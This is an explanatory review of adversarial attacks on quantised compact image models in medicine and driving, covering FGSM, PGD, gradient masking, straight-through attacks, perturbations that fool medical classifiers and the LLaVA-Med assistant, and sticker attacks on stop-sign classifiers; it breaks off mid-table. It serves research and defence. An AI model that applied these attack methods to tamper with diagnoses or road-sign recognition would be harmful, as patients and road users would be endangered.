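# Adversarial robustness of quantised compact models in medicine and driving

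## Adversarial examples, quantisation and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The alteration can be too slight for a person to see. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that shifting a photograph's pixel values by about one brightness level in an 8-bit image changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave it.

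Many of the neural networks that analyse medical images or road scenes run on phones, microcontrollers and the processors inside vehicles. To fit on these devices, a network usually has few parameters and stores them as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This conversion, called quantisation, rounds the network's numbers, and published accounts conflict on how the rounding affects security. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, state that low precision amplifies errors and so harms robustness. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, measured 8-bit networks and found them generally more robust than the full-precision originals. The choice of attacks may explain part of the conflict, as Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, suspect that conventional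 attacks are poorly suited to quantised hardware and so make it appear more robust than it is.

Adversarial robustness matters for two reasons. First, somebody may attack the model, although Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, doubt that many people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars misread signs. Second, even if nobody attacks, the model may have rare faults that random testing would probably miss. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas an adversarial search looks for the fault directly.

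### The attack as an optimisation problem

Take a classifier with parameters θ, a picture x (a long list of pixel values) and its correct label y. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

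Here δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixels, and ε is the perturbation budget. The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. If the model misclassifies x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used this formulation to treat attacks and defences as two halves of one problem. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the defender chooses θ to keep that maximum low.

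Huckelberry and colleagues call ε = 8/255 the standard budget, which lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction. It limits the L∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel. The same budget is written as 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and as 8 when they run from 0 to 255, so ε means little without its scale. L0 counts the changed pixels, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, and L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images. A sticker on a road sign has a small L0 and a very large L∞, so a result under one norm is almost no evidence of robustness under the other.

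Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why changing pixel values by eight steps out of 255 can matter. The model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 inputs, so at ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 867m, though no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which explains why a model can tolerate a grainy picture and still fail against a perturbation that nobody can see.

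Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the label. The natural measure for these attacks is the size of δ rather than the model's remaining accuracy. Most attacks in the field are untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong label.

Real attackers need not keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit is artificial, but defend it on the ground that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, although withstanding the bounded changes does not guarantee withstanding the realistic ones.

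### FGSM and PGD

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a network of ordinary size, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1, −1, or 0 where the gradient is zero), and the method moves each pixel by the full budget ε in that direction. For a linear classifier, this is the best possible attack within that budget. A logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under this attack at ε = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

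A deep network is not linear, and the direction that raises the loss at x may stop raising it halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The picture after t steps is xₜ, the step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, the budget is 8 levels and α is 2. FGSM moves the pixel straight to 92 or 108. PGD moves it to 98 or 102, recomputes the gradient, and may reverse direction several times, but always keeps the pixel between 92 and 108. Attackers usually run PGD several times, each from a different random point inside the budget.

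Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from ordinary floating-point networks, whose gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks differ in how much of the model they need to see. Costa and Pinto's division is convenient for small devices:

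| Attack | What the attacker has | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights, hence gradients; for a quantised network also its scales and zero-points | FGSM, PGD |
| Gray-box | The output probabilities | ZOO, Square Attack |
| Black-box | The final decision only | Boundary Attack, GeoDA |
| Transfer | Full access to a different model | FGSM or PGD on the stand-in |

Gray-box attacks have no access to the gradient, so they work by trial and error. ZOO shifts one pixel up and down by a small amount h and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h to estimate the slope for that pixel. Square Attack adds random square patches of noise and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. The Boundary Attack needs only the model's decision. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the model already misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original,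 keeping it misclassified. This can take thousands of queries for a single example.

A transfer attack works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. The attacker computes the perturbation on a stand-in model and then feeds the altered image to the target. For a quantised network, the obvious stand-in is the floating-point network from which the manufacturer made it. An attacker without that file can query the device, record its outputs and train an imitation, as Huckelberry and colleagues did.

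Definitions of "gray-box" and "black-box" vary across the literature. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for any partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture without the weights, and count an attack that sees confidence scores as black-box. Square Attack, which uses these scores, is therefore black-box under their definitions but falls into a different category in some other documents.

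### Rounding a network to eight bits

Quantisation maps a real number x, now a weight or an intermediate value inside the network and no longer a whole picture, to an integer q:

q = clip( round(x/S) + Z )

The scale S is the width of one step, the zero-point Z is the integer that stands for the real number 0, and the clip forces the result into the available range, which for a signed 8-bit integer (int8) is −128 to 127. The inverse recovers an approximation:

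x̂ = S · (q − Z)

*Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) sets out this scheme for TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT), Google's software for small devices. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* still uses the same formula, with the zero-point of weights fixed at 0.

Suppose the values in some layer lie between 0 and 6. Dividing that range into 255 steps gives S = 6/255 ≈ 0.02353, and Z = −128 maps zero to the lowest integer. The value 2.5 becomes 2.5/0.02353 = 106.25, which rounds to 106, and adding Z gives q = −22. Converting back gives 0.02353 × (−22 + 128) = 2.494, a rounding error of 0.006. For values inside the range, this error can never exceed half a step, here about 0.012. A value of 6.8 lies outside the range, so it is clipped to 127 and comes back as 6.0, an error of 0.8. *A White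 Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice of S as a trade-off between these two errors, because a wider step clips less but rounds more coarsely.

Quantised networks differ in how much of their arithmetic they round. Weight-only quantisation stores the weights as integers but keeps the activations, the values that flow from layer to layer, in floating point. This mostly saves storage. Full-integer quantisation converts both, so the chip multiplies 8-bit integers, adds the products in a 32-bit accumulator and scales the sum back to 8 bits for the next layer. Google's software also offers an intermediate option, dynamic-range quantisation, which stores activations in floating point and rounds them at run time for operations that support it. Google's *Post-training quantization* lists full-integer models as four times smaller and at least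 three times faster than the originals. This speed-up is much smaller than the sixteenfold reduction in computation for multiplication that Nagel and colleagues derive from the bit widths alone.

A network can be quantised in two ways. Post-training quantisation converts a finished float32 network, using at most a small sample of data to set the ranges. Quantisation-aware training simulates the device's rounding of weights and activations in the forward pass, but keeps the underlying weights in floating point so that training can adjust them by tiny amounts. The survey *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) reports that this can take hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data.

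Nagel and colleagues say the extra training is mostly not worth it at 8 bits, since simple conversion usually comes close to floating-point accuracy. Jacob and colleagues had earlier found that small models lost significant accuracy. One cause was that all channels in a layer shared a single scale, even though their weight ranges could differ by a factor of more than 100, which left hardly any resolution for the channels with small weights. Google's current specification allows each channel its own scale, which removes that cause. Neither comparison covers accuracy under attack.

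### Compact models and the chips that run them

A compact model has few parameters and needs few operations per picture, either by design or because somebody cut down a larmodel. MobileNet, a family of image networks designed for phones, is the usual example. Compactness is separate from quantisation, since a MobileNet can run in float32 and a very large network can run in int8. But the two interact. Jacob and colleagues point out that older networks such as AlexNet have so many surplus parameters that compressing them is a weak test of a quantisation method, and that quantising an already efficient network is a harder one. Size may also affect security, because Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean pictures.

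The hardware falls roughly into three classes. A microcontroller, such as one built on an Arm Cortex-M design, typically has one core running at tens to hundreds of megahertz and at most a few megabytes of memory, split between Flash for the program and weights and SRAM for working values. It cannot run a Unix-like operating system. A network with a million parameters takes 4 megabytes in float32 and 1 megabyte in int8, and this difference often decides whether it fits. SRAM is even more limited. A 96-by-96 colour picture takes about 28 kilobytes as 8-bit integers and about 111 kilobytes in float32, so a chip with 100 kilobytes of SRAM could not hold even the input in float32.

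A phone has gigabytes of memory and several cores running at gigahertz speeds, often with an accelerator for integer arithmetic. It can run float32 networks, but more slowly and using more battery power. An embedded GPU, the kind of board used in robots and vehicles, also has gigabytes of memory, and its hundreds or thousands of parallel arithmetic units perform trillions of operations per second. It handles floating point well, so results labelled "int8" can include float32 operations. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of networks that decode brain signals, reports int8 speeds on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, where the software uses integers where possible and float32 otherwise.

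Costa and Pinto warn that rounding rules, network size and network shape differ between these classes, so a finding about int8 on a GPU may not hold for int8 on a microcontroller.

### Why rounding hides the gradient

In the worked example, every value between about 2.482 and 2.506 is quantised to the same integer. A plot of the quantised value against the original is therefore a staircase, with zero slope along each step and an undefined slope at each jump. The gradient is a product of slopes from the output back to the input, so a single layer of zero slopes makes it zero. FGSM then computes sign(0) = 0 for every pixel and returns the image unchanged. A careless evaluator would conclude that the attack had failed and the network was perfectly robust.

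This is gradient masking, in which the model offers no useful gradients but the adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year with claims of white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one in part.

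Rounding can also affect trial-and-error attacks such as ZOO, which estimate the gradient by nudging the input. If the nudge h is too small, the rounded value does not change and the estimated slope is zero; if h is large enough to move the value to the next step, the estimate may explode. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes. On average, 70.2% of the entries were zero for the float32 network, 72.7% for a 16-bit version and 88.2% for int8. The float32 figure is already high, so rounding explains only the increase. Costa and Pinto also report earlier work that found exploding and vanishing gradients when activations were in low precision, but not when only the weights were. This fits the mechanism, because rounded weights are still constants and the output remains a smooth or nearly smooth function of the picture.

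The standard way to get around the zero slope of rounding is the straight-through estimator. The software rounds as usual on the forward pass, but when it computes the gradient on the backward pass, it uses a slope of 1 instead of 0. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that the estimate is biased and that, beyond a single layer, even its sign may be wrong. Still, it works well enough that quantisation-aware training depends on it.

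Athalye and colleagues turned the trick into an attack. Their target was a classifier f behind a filter g that changes the picture only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. They ran the true filter forwards and treated it as the identity backwards:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x)

Each step is slightly off, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors average out. The forward pass must run through the actual system, so that the attacker measures its true loss and approximates only the direction of each step. The same substitution can be used for rounding inside a network.

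Costa and Pinto did not use the straight-through estimator. They say networks in the TensorFlow Lite Micro format lack what it requires, and they ran white-box attacks only on the float32 originals. This looks more like a limit of the tools than of what an attacker could do. An attacker with the weights, scales and zero-points could rebuild the network with simulated rounding, much as Jacob and colleagues do for training, and take straight-through gradients from the copy. Strictly speaking, that would be a transfer attack, but from a copy nearly identical to the target.

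### What a failed attack proves

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, it would be measured against the best possible attack within that budget, but this is usually impossible to compute. Because the attack used may be weaker than the best one, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, but when an attack fails, another attack or different settings might still succeed.

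Using several attacks can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than using one, provided that the evaluator combines the results picture by picture. Imagine 1,000 test pictures, of which a network classifies 880 correctly. PGD fools it on 500 of those, leaving 380, or 38%. Square Attack fools it on only 450, leaving 430, or 43%. But if 100 of those 450 are pictures on which PGD failed, only 280 pictures survive both attacks, and the bound drops to 28%. AutoAttack, a popular package, combines attacks in this way. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of two self-tuning versions of PGD, Square Attack, and a method that searches for the nearest decision boundary, all with fixed settings so that evaluators cannot weaken them by accident.

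Masking often betrays itself through results in the wrong order. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs, and Carlini and colleagues add the comparison with transfer attacks:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. PGD can do whatever FGSM does and then improve on it, so if FGSM does more damage, PGD has got stuck. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found this in the published evaluation of a defence named Sabre, where accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one step of FGSM. Correcting a single line of code broke the defence.
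- An attack without gradients beats a white-box attack, although it has less information to work with.
- A transfer attack beats a direct one. Costa and Pinto's int8 network for CIFAR-10 kept 82.3% accuracy when Square Attack worked on it directly. When they ran the same attack on the float32 version and carried the pictures over, accuracy fell to 29.9%.
- A larger budget does not bring more success.
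- An unlimited budget does not bring complete success. An attacker who may change every pixel at will can swap the picture for one of something else, so any accuracy that remains reflects a broken attack.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.

The third sign is the most informative for quantised networks. Testing with the direct attack alone would have put the 8-bit network's robustness at 82.3%, more than 50 points higher than its robustness to adversarial images made on another network.

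The five signs can reveal gradient masking but cannot rule it out, since some masked models show none of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a clean result as proof that a defence was sound. Carlini and colleagues say much the same about their own, longer checklist. They regard adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, as the most important part of evaluating a defended model.

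*AERIAL* does this check properly on quantised networks. At a budget of 0.005, a direct attack left one simulated int8 network with 22.57% accuracy after post-training quantisation and 22.52% after quantisation-aware training. Perturbations computed on the float32 version left 22.78% and 22.70%. The direct attack was stronger in both cases, as it should be, but only by about 0.2 percentage points. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining accuracy, though a better attack could still lower all four figures.

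## Attacks on medical image models

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) started much of the debate about adversarial examples in medicine. The team built three classifiers from public image collections. The first detected diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the retina, the second detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and the third distinguished melanoma from benign moles in magnified photographs of skin. All three began as copies of ResNet-50, a large image network already trained to classify everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. Developers of medical models commonly take such a pre-trained network and continue training it on medical images.

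The attackers ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about five brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They also pasted in an adversarial patch, a visible sticker-like picture optimised over many images, positions and rotations so that it works on any image. Each attack had a white-box version and a transfer version, computed on a second ResNet-50 that they had trained separately. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary medical image, the one to which the classifier gave the highest probability of the class that they wanted it to output. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

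| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Accuracy understates the harm done by the ordinary patch. A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every diseased image scores below every healthy one. With the ordinary patch, the X-ray classifier was still 92.1% accurate, but its AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than guessing. Accuracy can stay high when one class dominates the test set. The adversarial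 patches were far more harmful, with AUCs close to 0 on all three tasks.

### Motive and access

Finlayson and colleagues argued that medicine offers both a motive and an opportunity for adversarial attacks. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) brought the argument to a wider readership in *Science*.

The 2018 paper's argument begins with the financial motive for fraud. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud in 2011 as high as $272 billion. Sums this large would motivate fraud of any kind, whether or not it involved attacking an image model. The paper's example is a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, and that fraud apparently did not depend on deceiving a neural network.

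The argument also depends on software deciding who gets paid. If an insurer covered mole removal only when a classifier confirmed melanoma, a dermatologist could alter the photograph. If a regulator let software measure tumours in a drug trial, the drug company could alter the scans taken after treatment. An insurer could also alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for surgery. This was a prediction in 2018, but a year later Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues reported that insurers were using machine learning to process billing codes and that many had begun to ask for images or text as proof. Fooling the model gains an attacker less if a doctor still makes the final decision, but Finlayson and colleagues argue that a fraudster would pick borderline images, on which specialists disagree anyway, so a human check would expose nothing.

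Hospitals rely on a handful of standard networks, which makes transfer attacks easier, and they update software slowly. As late as 2013, most still used a disease coding scheme published in 1978. But an attacker also needs access to the images, because a PGD perturbation works only if someone changes the file after the scanner produces it and before the model reads it. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) points out that a fraudulent clinic or company is already inside the system. It also cites an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Any outsider could download these images, perhaps to train a stand-in model, but that would not by itself let them replace an image on its way to a classifier.

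An insider who can alter an image can usually do something simpler, such as submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues reply that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could therefore catch a swapped image by comparing it with earlier ones, whereas an image with an adversarial perturbation is still recognisable as the same patient's. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if insurers run such checks. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to start by swapping images and to turn to perturbations once insurers look for swaps. Upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, needs no image and is already rampant. A fairly cheap countermeasure to perturbations is for the camera to store a hash, a short code computed from the file, at the moment of capture,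 so that any later change to the pixels will show up.

Nobody appears to have recorded a real attack of this kind on a medical image model. The *Science* article stated in 2019 that such attacks had yet to be found in health care, and the review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* called the risk "somewhat theoretical at present". The later research discussed below reports only experiments. But research papers are not incident records, and a successful attack would be hard to notice, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that none has happened. Fraudsters plausibly have a motive, but the case that they would choose this method over easier ones is much weaker.

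### Are medical images easier to attack than natural ones?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for retinal images, chest X-rays and skin lesions. With a perturbation limit of 1/255, PGD cut accuracy to 0% on retinal images and chest X-rays and to 0.43% on skin lesions. They noted that attacks on natural images often need a limit above 8/255.

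The comparison with natural images is unfair because the natural-image figure comes from another paper, where the attacks were targeted. The attacks on medical images were untargeted, and with two classes there is only one wrong label to reach, whereas a targeted attack on ImageNet must reach one particular label out of a thousand. Some of the perturbation budgets are also too small to matter in practice. At 0.3/255, PGD left the X-ray classifier with 0.56% accuracy, but saving the altered picture as an ordinary 8-bit image would round every pixel back to its original value, because the changes are less than half a brightness step.

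Researchers have offered several reasons why medical images might be unusually vulnerable:

- **Standardised views.** Hospitals take images with fixed positioning and exposure, so a perturbation need not survive changes of angle or light. This makes the attacker's job easier, but it does not make the classifier itself more fragile.
- **Similar backgrounds.** Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, argue that healthy and diseased images look so alike that adversarial noise across the whole picture can outweigh the difference between them.
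- **Few labels.** Labelled medical images are scarce. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, add that the collections are often imbalanced, which encourages overfitting.
- **Oversized networks.** Ma and colleagues put most weight on this one. They found that the loss rises very steeply around medical images and blamed networks that are too complex for a simple task.

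The survey also reports that several works found medical images more vulnerable, and later papers repeat the claim, including *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy on small devices. The label explanation fits the results of Ma and colleagues poorly. Their skin classifier had the smallest training set, with 18,438 images against 75,397 for the retina classifier, yet it was the hardest to fool. FGSM at 1/255 left it with 29.98% accuracy and the other two with less than 2%. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

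The explanation about network size has better support. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared a plain five-layer network with ResNets of 8 to 50 layers. All were about equally accurate on unaltered images. At the attack budget where the networks differed most, the five-layer network was 88.37% accurate on chest X-rays under PGD, and ResNet-50 was 0.83% accurate. This is encouraging for compact models, but the only attacks were FGSM and PGD, so masked gradients could account for some of the gap. The advantage also depended on ordinary training. After training on adversarial examples, ResNet-50 did best on optical coherence tomography (OCT), a type of retinal scan, with 67.95% accuracy against 47.28% for the 8-layer ResNet. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that a network needs extra capacity to withstand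 strong attacks.

Bortsova and colleagues concluded that medical systems may not be very easy to attack when the attacker cannot see the model, because the perturbations in their transfer attacks became visible before they became highly effective. But the networks in that experiment started from random weights. When the target and the attacker's stand-in model were both pre-trained on ImageNet and shared an architecture, an almost imperceptible perturbation (ε = 0.02) cut the AUC on retinal images from 0.94 to 0.00. Without pre-training, it fell from 0.86 to 0.44. Training the stand-in on different images raised the AUC under attack to 0.56, and halving the number of those images raised it to 0.75.

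These figures help to explain the transfer results of 2018. Finlayson and colleagues used the same pre-trained architecture for both networks, which is close to the best case for an attacker. A manufacturer that trains on private images is harder to attack this way. Pre-training did not always help the attacker, however. On tissue slides, where it did not improve accuracy, it weakened transfer in the main experiment.

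More recent work suggests that medical networks fail for much the same reason as others. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used PGD to alter training images until a network gave each one a randomly chosen label, then trained a second network on the altered images with those labels. A specialist would have seen ordinary images with false labels. The second network still reached 59.24% accuracy on unaltered tissue images with their true labels, compared with 11% for guessing. It could only have learned from patterns that are too faint for people to see but still predict the diagnosis. Earlier researchers had found such patterns in natural images, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

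Ordinary networks in this study kept at most 0.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Networks trained on adversarial examples kept 57% to 74%, but lost 2 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. A second 2026 study, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, reports no such loss, though its network has the narrower task of finding faint objects in scans of a test dummy. Adversarial training cut the success rate of optimisation-based attacks on that network's classifications to 7%.

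Other researchers have questioned the measurements. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) argues that the share of successful attacks does not measure how visible the changes are. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) does not use a pixel budget. Its attack adjusts the text input of an image generator until the generator produces a plausible X-ray that the classifier gets wrong.

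Ordinary medical classifiers are very easy to fool when the attacker has their weights, but there is little evidence that they are easier to fool than comparable classifiers of natural images.

### Attacks on the tokeniser

Some newer medical systems run an image through a tokeniser, which converts it into a sequence of discrete codes, before passing it to a classifier. The tokeniser's encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called features. Its quantiser then replaces each list with an entry from a fixed set, usually the nearest entry in a learned codebook. This process quantises image features and is separate from storing weights in 8 bits. A tokeniser can run entirely in float32 and still produce discrete codes, so its failures are not evidence about int8 networks.

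Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, attacked four tokenisers on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesion images. MedITok and UniTok share an architecture with several codebooks, but only MedITok was trained on medical images. VQ-16 has one codebook, and FSQ rounds each feature to fixed levels without a codebook. The codes can be used for classification by two paths. On the reconstruction path, a decoder turns the codes back into an image, which a classifier then classifies. On the token path, a simple classifier uses the coded features directly.

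One attack used the correct diagnosis and followed the gradient through the encoder, quantiser, decoder and image classifier. The other needed no label and no classifier. It used only the tokeniser's public weights and pushed the features towards the boundary where the code changes, and then as far beyond it as possible. At ε = 2/255, the average AUCs were:

| Tokeniser | Reconstruction: clean | With label | Label-free | Token: clean | With label | Label-free |
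|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-16 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.762 | 0.836 |
| MedITok | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.923 | 0.919 | 0.744 | 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.946 | 0.000 | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.764 | 0.721 |
| FSQ | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.769 |

The attack with labels destroyed the reconstruction path on every tokeniser and did moderate damage to the token path. On MedITok, the label-free attack damaged the token path more than the reconstruction path. Loughzali and colleagues conclude that a tokeniser has no single level of robustness. That is fair, but the surviving token-path scores may overstate robustness, because none of the attacks followed the gradient of the classifier that reads the codes. An attack aimed at that classifier might well lower those scores.

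A control experiment showed that the damage comes from shifting features to distant codes. The researchers ran a version of the label-free attack that stopped pushing once a code had changed. It changed 99.3% of MedITok's codes, slightly more than the full attack's 98.6%, yet the token-path AUC stayed at 0.868. The full attack moved the features more than twice as far. Neighbouring codes probably stand for similar features, so crossing one boundary matters little.

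The same label-free perturbation also fooled LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its image encoder. LLaVA-Med had correctly answered 99 basic questions about the type of image or the part of the body. Under the perturbation at ε = 8/255, it got 1% of them right, against 98% with random noise of the same size. It also reported diabetic retinopathy in all seven healthy retinas it had previously classified correctly, and called all six malignant lesions benign. The samples were small, drawn from 20 images per collection.

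None of six defences protected both paths. Adding random noise to the pixels raised MedITok's token-path AUC at 8/255 from 0.104 to 0.828, but barely helped VQ-16 or FSQ. Retraining the encoder or decoder seemed to protect the reconstruction path until the attack used straight-through gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done against filters. The AUC then fell to about 0 on every tokeniser except FSQ, which kept part of its score on two of the three collections. One defence came with a mathematical guarantee that small perturbations would not change the answer, but a classifier can also meet that guarantee by giving every image the same answer. For FSQ, the guarantee covered at least 98% of the images in two collections, but accuracy there was exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

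### When the model is in a handheld device

Running a model on a handheld scanner or phone changes who can reach the image and the model. In a hospital, the image file may pass through archives, workstations and a network before a server analyses it, and someone could alter it at any of these points. A handheld device can take the picture and classify it on the same chip, which leaves an outsider few chances to change the pixels. Hashing the image to detect tampering also helps less on such a device, because there are few steps between capture and analysis.

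The model, on the other hand, is easier to access. A server can keep its weights private, but someone who owns the device may be able to copy them from its memory and prepare a white-box attack. If the manufacturer sells thousands of identical units, one copy of the weights is enough to prepare an attack on all of them. The attacker also does not need to compute a new perturbation for each patient. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* shows that a single, almost imperceptible perturbation can make a classifier fail on most images.

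The operator also controls the camera. Finlayson and colleagues imagined an ophthalmologist who sticks an adversarial patch on the lens, so that every image already contains the attack when the device records it and a hash would not reveal it. They tested their patches only digitally, and a physical patch would have to work despite blur, changing light and an unsteady hand. A person looking at the image might also notice the patch. Turning the camera is less conspicuous. The *Science* article points out that rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to fool a classifier, and a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

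Working offline also makes simpler fraud easier. The device cannot compare a new photograph with the patient's earlier ones, so the operator can photograph somebody else's mole. Poor pictures may be a more common problem than fraud. Mouton and colleagues tested ordinary networks on OCT scans degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar faults, and accuracy fell from 82.90% to 27.72%. Networks trained on adversarial examples reached 60.90% on the degraded scans.

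## Attacks on driving models with stickers and patches

Attacks on driving models are mostly physical. An attacker who wants passing cars to misread a stop sign usually cannot get into the cars' computers, but anyone can walk up to the sign. The attacker therefore alters the scene that the camera records for the model.

The faint perturbations that fooled the medical models rarely survive being printed and then captured by a car's camera. A camera may not record a change of a few brightness steps, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly. The attacker also cannot control the background, which shifts as the car moves. As the car approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet away, the sign's width in the image grows eightfold, and the viewing angle and light may change too. Attackers therefore make a large, visible change in a limited area and disguise it as something ordinary, such as graffiti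 or dirt.

To make the change work in all these conditions, attackers optimise one pattern over many views at once:

minimise, over δ, the average over views v of L(θ, v(x + δ), y\*)

Here x is the sign, δ is the pattern on it, y\* is the wrong label the attacker wants, and each v is one way the camera might see the sign. A small loss now means the model gives the wrong label a high probability. A pattern that works from only one angle has a high average loss, so the optimisation discards it. Extra terms can confine the pattern to part of the sign and penalise colours a printer cannot produce.

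### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied this method to road signs. Their views combined photographs of real signs, taken from various distances and angles, with simulated changes such as cropping and altered brightness. They attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, recognised 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, had 95.7% accuracy.

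The goal was to make a stop sign register as a speed limit. The team photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle. For the driving test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images with the label that the attackers wanted:

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Fixed camera | Moving car |
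|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a sign with a faint pattern | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
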